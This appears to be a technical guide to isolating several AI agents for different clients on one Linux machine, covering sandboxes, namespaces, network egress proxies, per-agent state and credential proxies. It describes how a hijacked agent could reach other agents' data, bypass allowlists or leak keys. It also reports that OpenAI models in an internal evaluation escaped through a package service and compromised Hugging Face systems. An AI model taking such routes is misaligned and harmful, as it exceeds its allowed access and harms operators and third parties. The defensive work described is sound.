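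Sandlock needs no superuser rights, cgroups, images or namespaces. It turns every rule that an operator can fix in advance into Landlock rules and a seccomp filter, which the kernel enforces. Some decisions depend on details known only while the command runs, such as the address it tries to connect to. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor refuses the call or carries it out itself, much as OpenSSH's monitor does for its child. For a connection, it copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to connect, so the command can't swap in another address after the check.

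An operator can also tighten the rules while a task is running. If the coding agent installs a package and then tests it, the installation needs the network but the tests may not. The supervisor detects when the test program starts and can then remove network access. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the operator reviews them and decides whether to keep or discard them.

Wang and Zheng tested ten cases, including reading a forbidden file, connecting to a forbidden address and starting too many processes, and the tool applied the rules correctly in all ten. This confirms that it works in simple cases, but nobody was trying to get past it. The design also assumes that the kernel, the supervisor and the software that runs the agent can be trusted.

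Resource limits are Sandlock's weak point. Without cgroups, the supervisor has to count the memory a command requests and slow the command by repeatedly pausing and resuming it. Wang and Zheng consider this enough for buggy code but think cgroups are stronger against an attacker. For tenants who may attack each other, they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

| | OpenClaw with Docker | OpenShell | Sandlock |
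|---|---|---|---|
| What it confines | An agent's tools | An agent | One command, or one stage of a task |
| Files | Own directory tree, read-only system directory | Own directory tree and Landlock rules | Landlock rules |
| Network by default | None | Only what the operator allows | Only what the operator allows |
| Resource limits | Cgroups, if the operator sets limits | None described by NVIDIA | Supervisor's own count |

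On the example machine, Sandlock would be useful inside client 1's share, where it could prevent a package downloaded by the coding agent from accessing the rest of the source code. Separating client 1 from client 2 requires at least one container per agent, each container with its own UID range.

### Who may create a user namespace?

Separate UID ranges require user namespaces. A Docker service can create them, but it normally runs as superuser, even with UID translation on, so a flaw in the service could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Rootless containers need no superuser service, because Linux has let ordinary processes create user namespaces since version 3.8. A flaw in rootless container software would give an attacker only the rights of the account that runs it.

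But then every program on the machine can create user namespaces, including one that the hijacked mail agent writes. A process that creates a user namespace holds all capabilities inside it, and can use them to mount certain kinds of file system and set up its own network. This involves parts of the kernel that only the superuser could previously reach, so anyone who can run a program can try to exploit flaws in them. User namespaces have also had their own flaws. Linux man-pages records one, fixed in Linux 5.12, that let a superuser process with reduced capabilities create a program with rights the process should not have been able to grant.

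Ubuntu 24.04 restricts unprivileged user namespaces by default. An ordinary program can use them only if a profile in AppArmor, a security module with rules for individual programs, permits it. This reduces the risk from the mail agent's programs, but it also breaks some sandboxes. When Codex runs inside an OpenClaw container, it tries to create its own sandbox for shell commands, which requires a user namespace. On a restricted system, the command can fail before the shell starts.

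An administrator can fix this with an AppArmor profile for the OpenClaw service or by lifting the restriction for the whole machine. OpenClaw recommends the profile and treats the machine-wide change as a less secure fallback. The profile is clearly better on a machine with two clients, because lifting the restriction to fix client 1's coding agent would also lift it for any program that client 2 runs.

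It is safer still if trusted software creates the namespaces before an agent starts and a seccomp filter stops the agent from creating more. The agent still gets its own UID range. This doesn't help Codex, which needs to create namespaces for its inner sandbox. Sandlock avoids the problem because it can confine a command without any namespace.

### Settings that hand access back

A container can have all of these protections and still lose them to one setting.

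The most dangerous access to give an agent's container is the Docker socket, a Unix socket through which programs send requests to the container service. The service normally runs as superuser and can give a new container access to any folder on the host, so a process that can use the socket effectively has superuser rights. The process can also read the environment variables that an operator set for any container, including passwords.

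OpenClaw's gateway needs the Docker socket to start its agents' containers. Separate accounts don't protect two clients from each other if their gateways use the same Docker service, because an attacker who takes over client 1's gateway can use the service to reach client 2's files. Running the gateway itself in a container doesn't help if that container has access to the socket. Rootless containers avoid the problem because each account can run its own container software without superuser rights.

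Privileged mode removes most of the restrictions by giving a container all capabilities and access to the host's devices and turning off the standard seccomp filter. Operators may use it when a program fails in an ordinary container for unclear reasons. Docker's *How does it work?* calls the option "insecure". The page describes a feature of Docker Desktop, the company's version for personal computers, that puts every container in a user namespace. Docker claims that with this feature, even privileged containers can no longer be used to break into other containers. The feature is separate from the ordinary Docker service's UID translation.

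Host networking puts a container on the host's network, so the mail agent can again connect to services that accept connections from the same machine. OpenClaw blocks this setting. It also blocks a container from joining another container's network unless the operator turns on an override with "dangerously" in its name.

Shared writable folders are harder to avoid, because agents often need them. A folder from the host appears in the container with its real contents, and a read-only system directory doesn't protect it. OpenClaw also gives each agent the folders listed for all agents, in addition to its own. If an operator adds a writable folder to the general list because the coding agent needs it, the mail agent's container gets it too. Both agents run as user 1000 in their containers, so the hijacked mail agent can change any file the coding agent creates in that folder. The operator should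 list the folder under the coding agent alone and make it read-only wherever possible.

Installing software also gives operators a reason to loosen settings. OpenClaw can run an installation command when it creates a container, but the command needs network access, a writable system directory and superuser rights inside the container, and the default settings allow none of these. An operator who grants them for one installation may forget to revoke them. Building the programs into the image beforehand gives the coding agent its tools without changing the defaults.

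### OpenClaw's missing configuration checks

Early versions of OpenClaw did not check for dangerous container settings. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) found from the source code that these versions passed the operator's choices of shared folders, network and security profiles directly to Docker. The developers had assumed that all settings came from a trusted operator, but a malicious plugin or an agent with write access to the configuration could also change them. A hijacked agent with that access could have weakened its own container and possibly reached the host.

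The developers fixed the flaw before this analysis first appeared in March 2026. NIST's *CVE-2026-27002 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, dates from 19 February and lists 2026.2.15 as the first version without it. GitHub rated its severity high, at 7.7 out of 10. The fixed version refuses dangerous settings when it creates a container and warns about them in its security audit.

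The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenClaw had enforced no isolation of its own and relied on Docker's defaults. The code they describe supports this, but the line count alone would be weak evidence because a fix may include many lines of tests.

They also sorted 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and placed 39 at the container boundary, including two critical ones. An advisory reports a flaw, not an attack, and the number of advisories depends partly on how many people were looking for flaws. But the 39 show that the February flaw was not the only weakness around the containers.

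The first version of the fix checked each shared folder against a list of forbidden locations, such as system directories and the Docker socket, so it missed any sensitive location that wasn't on the list. Current versions also reject any folder outside the agent's approved workspace unless the operator overrides the rule, and they follow links to a folder's real location before checking it. The forbidden locations stay blocked even with the override.

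These checks can't detect whether a permitted folder holds files that another agent needs to keep private, so the operator still has to review each agent's settings. OpenClaw's `openclaw sandbox explain` command prints the settings in force, including which folders the container can reach.

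## How are agents kept apart on the network?

A container can hide client 2's ledgers from the mail agent but still let the agent connect to the database that holds them. Programs on the same machine often exchange data over network connections, which the kernel's checks on files and processes don't cover.

### Localhost

Suppose the coding agent is building a website for client 1 and starts a web server to test it. The server listens on port 8080. A port is a number the kernel uses to direct an incoming connection to the right program. The server's address is 127.0.0.1, or localhost, which on every computer means the computer itself, so traffic to it never leaves the machine.

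When the mail agent connects to port 8080 on localhost, the kernel connects it to whatever server is listening there, regardless of either program's UID. Strict file permissions on the source code don't protect it, because the server can read the files and send their contents to any program that connects. The connection identifies the caller only by the address 127.0.0.1, which is the same for every program on the machine.

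Many local services don't require a password from programs that connect through localhost. On a computer with one user, these programs are normally the user's own, so a password seems to add only inconvenience. Listening only on localhost also keeps out strangers on the Internet, who are often the only threat the developer had in mind.

hyperhive's *The operator/agent boundary* describes a service of this kind. hyperhive runs several agents in containers on one machine, and its operator approves or denies their requests through a web dashboard. The dashboard's programming interface has no login, so any program that can connect to it has the operator's authority. While the containers shared the host's network, every agent could reach it, and the division between operator and agents was "on the honour system". hyperhive now gives each agent its own network. The interface still has no login,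 so its safety depends on keeping it on localhost, and so does the safety of every operator function that the developers add to it.

### Namespaces, links and bridges

A network namespace gives its processes their own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, according to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. It also has its own localhost. In separate namespaces, the coding agent and client 2's database can use the same port number without a conflict, so the agent no longer has a reason to stop the database.

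Network namespaces also separate abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file. The Linux manual page *UNIX(7)* states that permissions have no meaning for these sockets. Separate accounts and directory trees therefore don't protect them, and other processes in the same network namespace can connect to a service that uses one.

A new network namespace has no connection to anything outside. To connect it, an operator creates a pair of virtual network devices. A packet sent into one immediately arrives at the other, as Linux man-pages' *veth(4)* describes. The operator puts one device in the agent's namespace and keeps the other on the host, usually attached to a bridge, which is a software switch that passes packets between all the links connected to it.

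hyperhive's *hive-network* gives a complete example. Each agent's namespace has a link to a bridge on the host and gets an address in a range that starts with 10.42.0. The host forwards the agents' traffic to the Internet. Its firewall accepts connections from the bridge only on a few ports, through which agents obtain an address, look up names and reach a web server in front of shared services such as the code repository. It drops any traffic from the bridge to the host's own localhost. An operator can open more ports, for example for a service that collects performance data, but every agent on the bridge can then use them.

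### One connection attempt in four set-ups

The attacker wants to see the unfinished website and has the mail agent connect to the coding agent's port 8080. Whether the connection succeeds depends on how the operator has set up the network.

If both agents use the host's network, the mail agent can connect to 127.0.0.1 and get the page, even if the agents have separate accounts or containers. A container on the host's network also shares the host's firewall. In hyperhive, a shared-network container that started its own firewall would rebuild the host's rules from its own empty list of ports and silently delete the openings the agents needed, so the developers turned the firewall off in those containers. A hostile program with the same rights could delete rules that protect other agents.

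When the agents share one bridge, the attacker can't reach the coding agent's web server through localhost, because 127.0.0.1 now refers to the mail agent's own namespace, where nothing listens on port 8080. But the bridge will deliver packets that the mail agent sends to the coding agent's address, such as 10.42.0.12. The attacker can then get the page if the web server listens on all of its namespace's addresses rather than only on localhost. Developers often configure servers in containers this way because they can't otherwise open the page from outside. The attacker doesn't need to know the address, since a program can quickly try all 254 in the range.

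The host's rules for incoming connections don't stop the mail agent from connecting to the coding agent, because those packets aren't addressed to the host. hyperhive's documentation lists rules for traffic from agents to the host but none for traffic between agents. An operator can block these connections with a rule on the bridge, or with a firewall in the coding agent's namespace, where the mail agent can't change it.

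Blocking a sandbox's Internet access doesn't necessarily stop it from reaching other services running alongside it. According to the documentation for Hawk, a platform from the AI evaluation organisation METR, a sandbox normally has no Internet access but can reach every other service in the same run of a task if the task's configuration file doesn't mention networks. Testing only whether an agent can open a public web page would miss this.

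In the third arrangement, each agent has a separate network. tsk-ai, a tool that runs agents in containers, creates a network for each task and deletes it afterwards. These networks have no gateway, meaning no machine that would pass traffic on to other networks, so the mail agent's packet cannot leave its own network. Separate bridges alone would not guarantee this, because a host that forwards agents' traffic to the Internet may also forward it between the agents' networks unless a firewall rule forbids it.

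tsk-ai's agents reach the outside through a shared proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others. The proxy is attached to every agent's network, so the attacker can ask it to connect to the coding agent's port 8080. It has to refuse such requests. The network proxy in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks localhost destinations by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

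The strictest arrangement gives the mail agent a Unix socket but no outside network. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a container in which name lookups and direct connections to other machines fail. The operator mounts one socket file into the container, which still works because the kernel finds it through the file system, and a proxy on the host listens at the other end. Many programs can only connect to a proxy through a port, so a small relay in the container listens on a local port and passes the traffic to the socket.

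If the coding agent is set up the same way, even the proxy has no route to its port 8080. The proxy must still block requests to local destinations, because it runs on the host. Otherwise, the mail agent could request 127.0.0.1 through the proxy and reach the host's own services, including any dashboard without a login.

| Set-up | Can the mail agent reach port 8080? | What else can it try? |
|---|---|---|
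| Shared host network | Yes | Every service on the host's localhost |
| One common bridge | Yes, if the server listens on all its addresses | Other agents on the bridge, and any host port open to it |
| Separate networks | No, unless the host or the proxy passes the connection on | The proxy, and whatever the proxy can reach |
| No network, one Unix socket each | No | The proxy, and whatever the proxy can reach |

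Client 1 still needs to see the website. hyperhive solves this problem for its agents' own web pages. Each agent serves its page on a Unix socket, and the host's web server connects to that socket and shows the page to the operator.

Connecting to a Unix socket requires write permission on its file, but the permissions on its directory matter too. hyperhive's socket directories long had mode 0777 because a setup routine kept undoing the developers' correction. Any process that could reach such a directory could replace an agent's socket with its own and receive whatever other programs sent to that agent. The directories now belong to the agents' own UIDs and have mode 0751, so other accounts can pass through them but can't change or list their contents.

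### Firewall rules for each account

Agents that have separate accounts but no containers all use the host's network. An operator can still restrict them individually, because the Linux firewall can check which UID owns the socket that a packet came from. Two rules are enough for the mail agent, which runs as UID 1001:

```
iptables -A OUTPUT -o lo -p tcp --dport 3128 -m owner --uid-owner 1001 -j ACCEPT
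iptables -A OUTPUT -m owner --uid-owner 1001 -j REJECT
```

The kernel applies the two rules for the mail agent's account in order. The first lets the agent connect to port 3128 on the same machine, where the agent's proxy listens. The second rejects everything else the account sends, including packets to the coding agent's port 8080 and to the Internet.

These rules cover only IPv4, the older version of the Internet's addressing system, so the operator needs matching rules for IPv6. A new agent with a new account starts without any restrictions, but the operator can reserve a range of UIDs for agents and reject traffic from the whole range by default. The firewall also checks only the UID of the process that sends the packet. If the mail agent gets another program, such as the system's name lookup service, to send something for it, the firewall checks that program's UID instead.

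Per-user rules don't work for containers on a bridge. According to iptables' *libxt_owner.man*, the owner match works only for packets that the machine itself generates, because forwarded packets have no socket attached. A packet from a container on a bridge reaches the host as forwarded traffic, so a rule about UID 1001 never matches it. An operator who moves the agents from plain accounts into such containers has to replace the per-user rules, because the old ones will stay in the list but no longer match the agents' traffic.

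On Windows, Codex combines accounts with firewall rules. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex creates dedicated local accounts, including CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and runs commands under them. OpenAI considered using Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual desktop that it called "a much stronger box", but decided against it because Codex has to work with the user's real files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

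Setting up the accounts requires an administrator's approval. Without it, Codex can run commands under a restricted form of the user's own account, so the firewall rule has no separate account to match. Codex then relies on offline settings in the commands' environment, a mode that OpenAI's documentation describes as weaker. The names of the two accounts suggest that they divide commands by network access, not by agent. The accounts protect a developer from an agent's commands, but separating two tenants would require more accounts.

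### Default denial, allowlists and proxies

Egress is network traffic that leaves an agent's environment. If the operator doesn't restrict it, the hijacked mail agent can send whatever it reads to the attacker and open a connection that lets the attacker work on the machine directly. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists missing egress controls among four failures that the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, kept finding over six months. Where strict controls were in place, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. NVIDIA gives no counts, so these findings rest on the judgement of experienced testers.

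NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the destinations that the agent's task requires, which are listed in an allowlist. The mail agent needs its mail server and, unless its model runs locally, the service that runs the model. The coding agent may need a code repository and a source of software packages. The agent must not be able to change these controls, because it could then add any destination to its own list.

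An ordinary firewall is a poor tool for allowlists because it sees numeric addresses. One address may serve thousands of websites, and a website's addresses can change from day to day. A proxy can work with names:

1. The agent's program asks the proxy to connect to a named site.
2. The proxy looks for the name on the agent's allowlist.
3. If the name is there, the proxy connects to the site and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it returns an error.

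In Codex's rules, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, while `**.example.com` covers both. A rule that denies a site always overrides one that allows it. An allowlist entry of `*` alone permits every public site that no other rule denies.

A firewall that blocks traffic by default still has to allow some. Seznam's documented firewall for agent containers always allows traffic to the name servers so that the agent can look up the sites on its allowlist. It allows this traffic only on port 53, the standard port for name lookups, so that an agent can't use a name server's address to reach the private network. Name lookups can also leak data, because an attacker who runs a domain's name server sees every name looked up in that domain. If the container has no network access and the proxy does the lookups, the proxy can check each name before any query leaves the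 machine.

Some programs ignore the settings that direct them to a proxy. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()`, a standard function in the Node.js programming environment, which ignores them by default. Such a program can't connect from a container whose only way out is the proxy, but if the settings are the only control, it connects directly and bypasses the allowlist. An attacker can also write a program that ignores the settings deliberately, so they don't enforce the allowlist unless the kernel blocks the other routes.

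Most web traffic is encrypted between the agent's program and the site, so the proxy can check only the site name that the program gave it. Anthropic warns that code in a sandbox may be able to use this to reach sites that are not on the list, for example by domain fronting, which hides the real destination behind the name of an allowed one. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can inspect the whole request. But the operator must then install a certificate that makes the agent's programs trust the proxy, and the proxy can read everything the agent sends, including passwords.

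Data can also leak through an allowed destination. The mail agent has to send mail, so the attacker can have it email client 1's messages to him through the permitted server. Similarly, egress controls stopped NVIDIA's testers from sending passwords out over the network, but the agents revealed the passwords in the chat instead.

### How the proxy knows which agent is calling

The bookkeeping agent may need to connect to client 2's bank, but the mail agent has no reason to. If all three agents share one allowlist, the attacker can use every destination on it. The proxy needs a separate list for each agent and a reliable way to tell the agents apart. Telling them apart matters even more if the proxy also adds passwords to requests so that the agents never hold them, because mistaking one agent for another would then let the attacker use client 2's password.

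The proxy has to identify which agent sent a request from the connection the request arrived on. It can't rely on a name given in a header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a web request, because the program that sends the request also writes its headers. The hijacked mail agent could claim to be the bookkeeping agent.

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system for running coding agents in which each sandbox has its own entrance to the proxy. The proxy ties each entrance to one agent, so a false name in a header has no effect. On macOS, the kernel lets a sandbox connect only to its own entrance, a single port on localhost, and blocks all other local ports and all outside addresses.

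On Linux, each Aegis OS sandbox has its own network namespace and can't reach the host's localhost. A small helper program in the sandbox listens on the port that programs use for the proxy. It forwards each connection to a Unix socket, and a relay on the host passes the traffic to that sandbox's entrance.

Sockets alone don't separate the agents here, because an agent in an Aegis OS sandbox on Linux can see most of the host's directory tree, including other agents' sockets. If the mail agent could connect to the bookkeeping agent's socket, the proxy would treat it as the bookkeeping agent. Aegis OS therefore gives each sandbox a random token that every connection to its socket must present. The caller supplies the token, as it would a header, but an attacker can't guess a random token as he could a name. This works only while other agents can't read the token, so the operator has to guard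 it like a password. Mounting only the agent's own socket in its container, as Anthropic's example does, adds a second barrier because the agent can't find the other sockets.

Zhao tested the egress controls with ten attacks. Each tried to send a credential to a forbidden site, both through the proxy and over a direct connection that bypassed it. No credential got out. When Zhao switched off the network confinement, the direct connection succeeded in all ten, so the proxy depended on the kernel to close the other routes. None of the ten attacks had one sandbox pose as another, so they provide no evidence about the tokens.

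The kernel can also identify callers. The program at the other end of a Unix socket can get from the kernel the UID a caller had when it connected, and the caller can't choose what the kernel reports. This works well if every agent has its own account, or its own UID range if the agents run in containers. Otherwise the proxy may get the same UID for all of them.

hyperhive also gives each agent its own socket and treats every request that arrives there as that agent's. Its developers keep the operator's actions off these sockets entirely. If an agent's socket accepted answers to questions meant for the operator, the agent could answer them itself.

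### When an agent takes over an allowed service

An agent can attack any service it is allowed to use. A package mirror, for example, keeps copies of public software packages on the internal network so that the coding agent can install them without Internet access. The mirror usually has Internet access, because it has to fetch the packages. An attacker who takes over the mirror through the coding agent can therefore send traffic from it to places the agent can't reach. This doesn't violate the agent's firewall rules, because the agent still sends packets only to a permitted address.

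In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal evaluation reached the Internet through an internal service meant to supply only software packages, then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

A service that agents may use needs its own limits on outgoing connections. A package mirror should be able to open connections only to the public package sources it copies, not to the agents. A web server that only displays pages may need no outgoing access at all.

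The proxy needs the most care, because it reads requests from every agent and has more network access than any of them. In tsk-ai's design, an attacker who took over the shared proxy would have a connection to every agent's network. On the example machine, client 1 and client 2 should each have a separate proxy with its own account and allowlist. An attacker who broke into client 1's proxy would then have no route to the bookkeeping agent.

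## Which state must each agent have to itself?

Accounts, containers and network rules protect an agent's data only if the operator has put that data inside the boundaries they create. The operator therefore needs a list of each agent's state, meaning everything the agent keeps or relies on between steps.

A file's function is a better guide than its name to whether an agent must have it to itself. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as part of an agent's "self-state" if changing it can influence what the agent later decides, which tools it uses or what it remembers. Self-state includes memory notes, the agent's rules, its assumptions about the user and any schedule of tasks that it starts by itself. The main risk with other state is that another agent could read it.

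| State | What a neighbour gains by reading it | What a neighbour gains by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | Ledgers, source code, mail | False figures or altered code that the client goes on to use |
| Conversation sessions | Everything the client told the agent, and every tool result | Text that the model treats as an earlier instruction or fact |
| Memory notes | The client's contacts, habits and projects | A false fact or standing order that affects later sessions |
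| Instructions and settings | The agent's tools, limits and standing approvals | Looser limits, or a new recurring task |
| Credentials | Access to outside services from any computer | The agent may log in to the attacker's account and upload the client's documents there |
| Caches | Names of packages, fragments of code, recently fetched pages | A tampered program that the agent runs next time |
| Logs | Commands, file names and sometimes passwords | Missing or false evidence after an attack |

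Operators easily overlook caches, because sharing them saves disk space and repeated downloads. If all three agents can write to a shared folder of downloaded packages, the hijacked mail agent can alter a package that the bookkeeping agent will run. Instead, a trusted process can fill the folder, and the agents can have read-only access to it.

Shared instructions carry the same risk. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in its own microVM, has a common store of skills (written instructions for particular kinds of task). Supported agents can read and write this store unless the developer turns it off when creating the sandbox, according to @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese report on Docker's own account of the product. All sandboxes that use the store share one trust boundary, because a skill that one agent changes becomes input for the next agent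 that loads it.

### Private conversations and private files

Two agents can have separate contexts, the running texts that their models continue, and still share all their files.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes MAPTA, a system that searches websites for security holes. A coordinating agent hands tasks to other agents, each with its own context, but all agents on a job work in one container and share its files, installed tools and credentials. The separate contexts help each agent focus on its task, and the shared container saves set-up time. Sharing a container is reasonable for agents that do one job for one owner. If client 1's agents ran this way, the coding agent's conversation would never appear in the mail agent's context, but the attacker could still open the source code with a shell command.

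OpenClaw can produce the opposite arrangement, in which an agent's files are private but others can read its conversations. By default, an agent in an OpenClaw sandbox can reach only its own session and sessions that descend from it. According to OpenClaw, this doesn't limit who can read the sandboxed agent's transcripts. Suppose client 1 puts the coding agent in a sandbox and leaves the mail agent outside, on the same gateway. The attacker then can't open the source code in the coding agent's container, but can read any code the agent displayed during its conversations.

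### OpenClaw's session keys

Each conversation in OpenClaw has a session key, a label that the gateway uses to load the right context when a message arrives. OpenClaw calls the key "a routing selector, not an authorization token", meaning that it identifies a conversation but doesn't grant access to it.

The gateway checks a caller's identity when the caller connects, for example with a password or a registered device. After that, it trusts an operator's connection throughout the gateway. Keeping the session keys secret wouldn't separate two clients, because an operator can list the sessions and read their histories. OpenClaw also has named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do, but it describes them as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between tenants.

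A hosting company could keep two clients' conversations from getting mixed up by giving them different session keys on one gateway, but this wouldn't protect the clients from each other. To protect them, the gateway would have to record each session's owner and check the caller's verified identity against it on every request. OpenClaw instead tells operators to run a separate gateway for each tenant.

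### SEAGENT's claim of non-interference

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which is designed to check an agent's tool calls and ties conversations and memory to individual users. Someone first labels each tool, agent and database, for example by how much harm a tool can do and whether its results are trustworthy. While an agent works, SEAGENT records the flow of information in a graph and checks the graph against a set of rules before each tool call. One rule blocks a tool from making consequential changes if unfiltered outside information has reached the agent that calls it.

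After each request, SEAGENT clears both the agent's context and the graph. If it cleared only the graph, a malicious instruction could stay in the context with no record of its source. If it kept both, it would raise false alarms, because an old web search would seem connected to a later, unrelated request.

A memory store holds earlier requests and results together with their sources. When a later request needs this information, a language model selects the relevant entries but returns only their entry numbers. SEAGENT then copies those entries into the context unchanged and puts their sources back into the graph. The model therefore can't make a hostile note appear to come from the user.

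For each user *u*, SEAGENT keeps a separate state:

S_u = (C_u, T_u, R_u, G_u, M_u)

The five parts are the agents' contexts, their tool calls and messages, the responses, the graph and the memory. Ji and colleagues claim that keeping these parts separate for each user guarantees non-interference, meaning nothing one user does can affect another's state. They argue that a user's calls and responses depend only on that user's context and memory, and that the graph depends only on the calls and memory.

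The first part of this argument conflicts with their own definition of an agent:

agent(c, E) = (T, r)

Here *c* is the agent's context, *E* is the new input, *T* is the set of calls the agent makes and *r* is its reply. *E* includes the user's request, tool results and database entries. The argument for non-interference leaves out *E*, but if client 1 can change something that a tool later returns to client 2's agent, client 1 affects *E* and, through it, that agent's calls.

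In the paper's smart-home example, a guest uses such a tool to leave a message, which the homeowner's agent later reads. The guest's words enter the owner's context even if the two users have completely separate memories. SEAGENT's rules may block a harmful action that follows, but the owner's state has already changed.

Non-interference would require that no tool or database returns anything another user can change. Ji and colleagues assume only that the tools come from a trusted supplier, which doesn't cover the messages or web pages the tools fetch. They also assume that an attacker can't tamper with the running system. On a shared machine, the operator has to use accounts or containers to prevent such tampering, because SEAGENT can't protect client 2's memory if the mail agent can write to the file that holds it.

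AgentDojo simulates office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In tests on it, attacks that put malicious instructions into tool results succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. Ji and colleagues did not test attacks by one user on another because they considered the isolation design sufficient.

### Copy-on-write workspaces

Some files have to be private while an agent works on them and shared afterwards. Suppose client 1 adds a second coding agent to the same project. If both agents write directly to the project's files, one can overwrite the other's work, and a half-finished experiment by either can break the program for both.

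A copy-on-write clone gives each agent its own copy of the project, using much less time and disk space than a full copy. The clone initially shares the original's data blocks on the disk. When an agent changes a file, the file system writes the changed data to new blocks and leaves the original as it was.

Zhao's Aegis OS builds its workspaces this way:

1. It clones the project into a private workspace and keeps a second clone, the baseline, as a record of the starting point. It leaves out the version history and some bulky folders that tools can recreate.
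2. The agent edits, compiles and tests in its workspace, and the sandbox blocks it from writing to the project itself. The agent can save snapshots and return to one if an experiment fails.
3. When the agent asks to commit its work, Aegis OS compares three versions of each changed file: the baseline, the project's current version and the agent's version. If the project's version hasn't changed since the baseline, it accepts the agent's. If another agent has changed different lines, it combines the changes. If both have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole commit and reports the lines.
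4. An operator can also require a test, such as compiling the merged program inside the sandbox. This catches changes that don't overlap but don't work together, for example when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name.
5. If the checks pass and a person has approved the commit, Aegis OS writes the changes to the project.

The person can approve each commit or approve all commits for a limited time, such as an hour. Changes to files that other programs may run automatically, such as build scripts, need separate approval even during that time. Otherwise a hijacked agent could put a command in a build script and wait for the client to run it outside the sandbox.

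To find changed files quickly, Aegis OS skips any file whose size and modification time match the baseline. An agent could hide an edit by keeping the file's size the same and resetting its modification time, but Aegis OS would then leave the edit out of the commit, so it would never reach the project.

Zhao had three agents change different parts of one file. When they wrote to it directly, only the last agent's change survived, but Aegis OS kept all three changes. It also caught conflicting edits to the same line in all ten trials and, with a compiler check, mismatched function names in all ten. Each set of trials repeated one simple conflict, so the results confirm that the method works but don't indicate how often it would fail on a large project.

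Zhao also measured how long it takes to set up a workspace with 1,000 files and 78 MB of data. The times are in milliseconds, and APFS, btrfs and ext4 are file systems.

| Method | macOS, APFS | Linux, btrfs | Linux, ext4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis OS | 6.3 | 15.6 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary copy (`cp -R`) | 205 | 9.9 | 30.6 |
| Git's own separate workspace (`git worktree add`) | 125 | 57 | 64 |

Aegis OS can clone a whole directory with one system call on APFS, but on Linux it has to clone each file separately. On btrfs, the ordinary Linux copy command also shares blocks by default, and it was faster than Aegis OS even though only its time includes starting the program. On ext4, which can't share blocks, both methods copy all the data. The Linux tests ran in a virtual machine, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

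The main advantage of Aegis OS over an ordinary copy is the checked merge. Set-up speed is no reason to choose it on Linux. Block sharing saves a lot of space. On APFS, workspaces for ten agents that each changed 25 files took up 19.5 MB, compared with 781.2 MB for full copies.

A private workspace stops other agents from changing its files, but not necessarily from reading them. The macOS sandbox rules that Zhao prints block an agent from writing outside its own folders, but they block reading only in listed places where people usually keep credentials, and other agents' workspaces aren't listed. Client 2's ledgers would still need a separate account or container to keep other agents from reading them.

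Some products make private workspaces optional. According to @IT, an agent in Docker Sandboxes works on the developer's real project folder by default and gets a private copy only if the developer starts it with the `--clone` option. Without that option, a hijacked agent can alter build scripts and Git hooks, which are small programs that Git runs automatically. The developer may then run the altered scripts and hooks on the host, and changes to hooks don't appear in Git's usual diff.

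### Credentials the agent never holds

File permissions can keep client 1's passwords from the bookkeeping agent, but not from the agent that uses them. If the coding agent can read its GitHub access key, an attacker who hijacks that agent can read the key too.

Aegis OS gives the agent a placeholder, such as `$AOS_SECRET_GH`, instead of the real key. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the key. This is safe only if the proxy reliably identifies the calling agent and checks where the request is going.

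The rules for each key can specify a site, a type of request and a part of the site. The coding agent's key might work for reading and posting under client 1's project, but not for deleting anything or publishing a page elsewhere on GitHub. The agent needs GitHub for its work, but the site also hosts many other people's projects. Without the second restriction, an attacker could use client 1's key to publish the source code elsewhere on the site. The proxy also searches outgoing requests for known secrets and for text in the format of common access keys.

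An attacker who never sees the key can't use it from another computer, but can still use it through the hijacked agent. Docker Sandboxes treats SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines, in a similar way. According to @IT, code in the sandbox can log in with the developer's key through a program on the host, but can't copy the key. Zhao also acknowledges that an agent with permission to post on a project's page could post private source code there, or disguise a secret so that the proxy's search misses it.

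### Credential leaks from working sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes also keeps real access keys on the host and has a proxy add them to requests. A flaw in this proxy, CVE-2026-136998, could leak the keys even though the microVM confined the agent.

The flaw involved kits, packages of agent settings that often come from third parties. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese report based on BleepingComputer's coverage, explains the error. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded which sites could receive the key. On later runs, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as GitHub, not that the request was going to an approved site. A malicious update to the kit could therefore name the attacker's server as the destination, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

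The log recorded that the proxy had allowed a connection but not that it had added a key, so an administrator who checked the log would have seen nothing unusual.

Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, discovered the flaw. It was present in versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 and affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key for Anthropic and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

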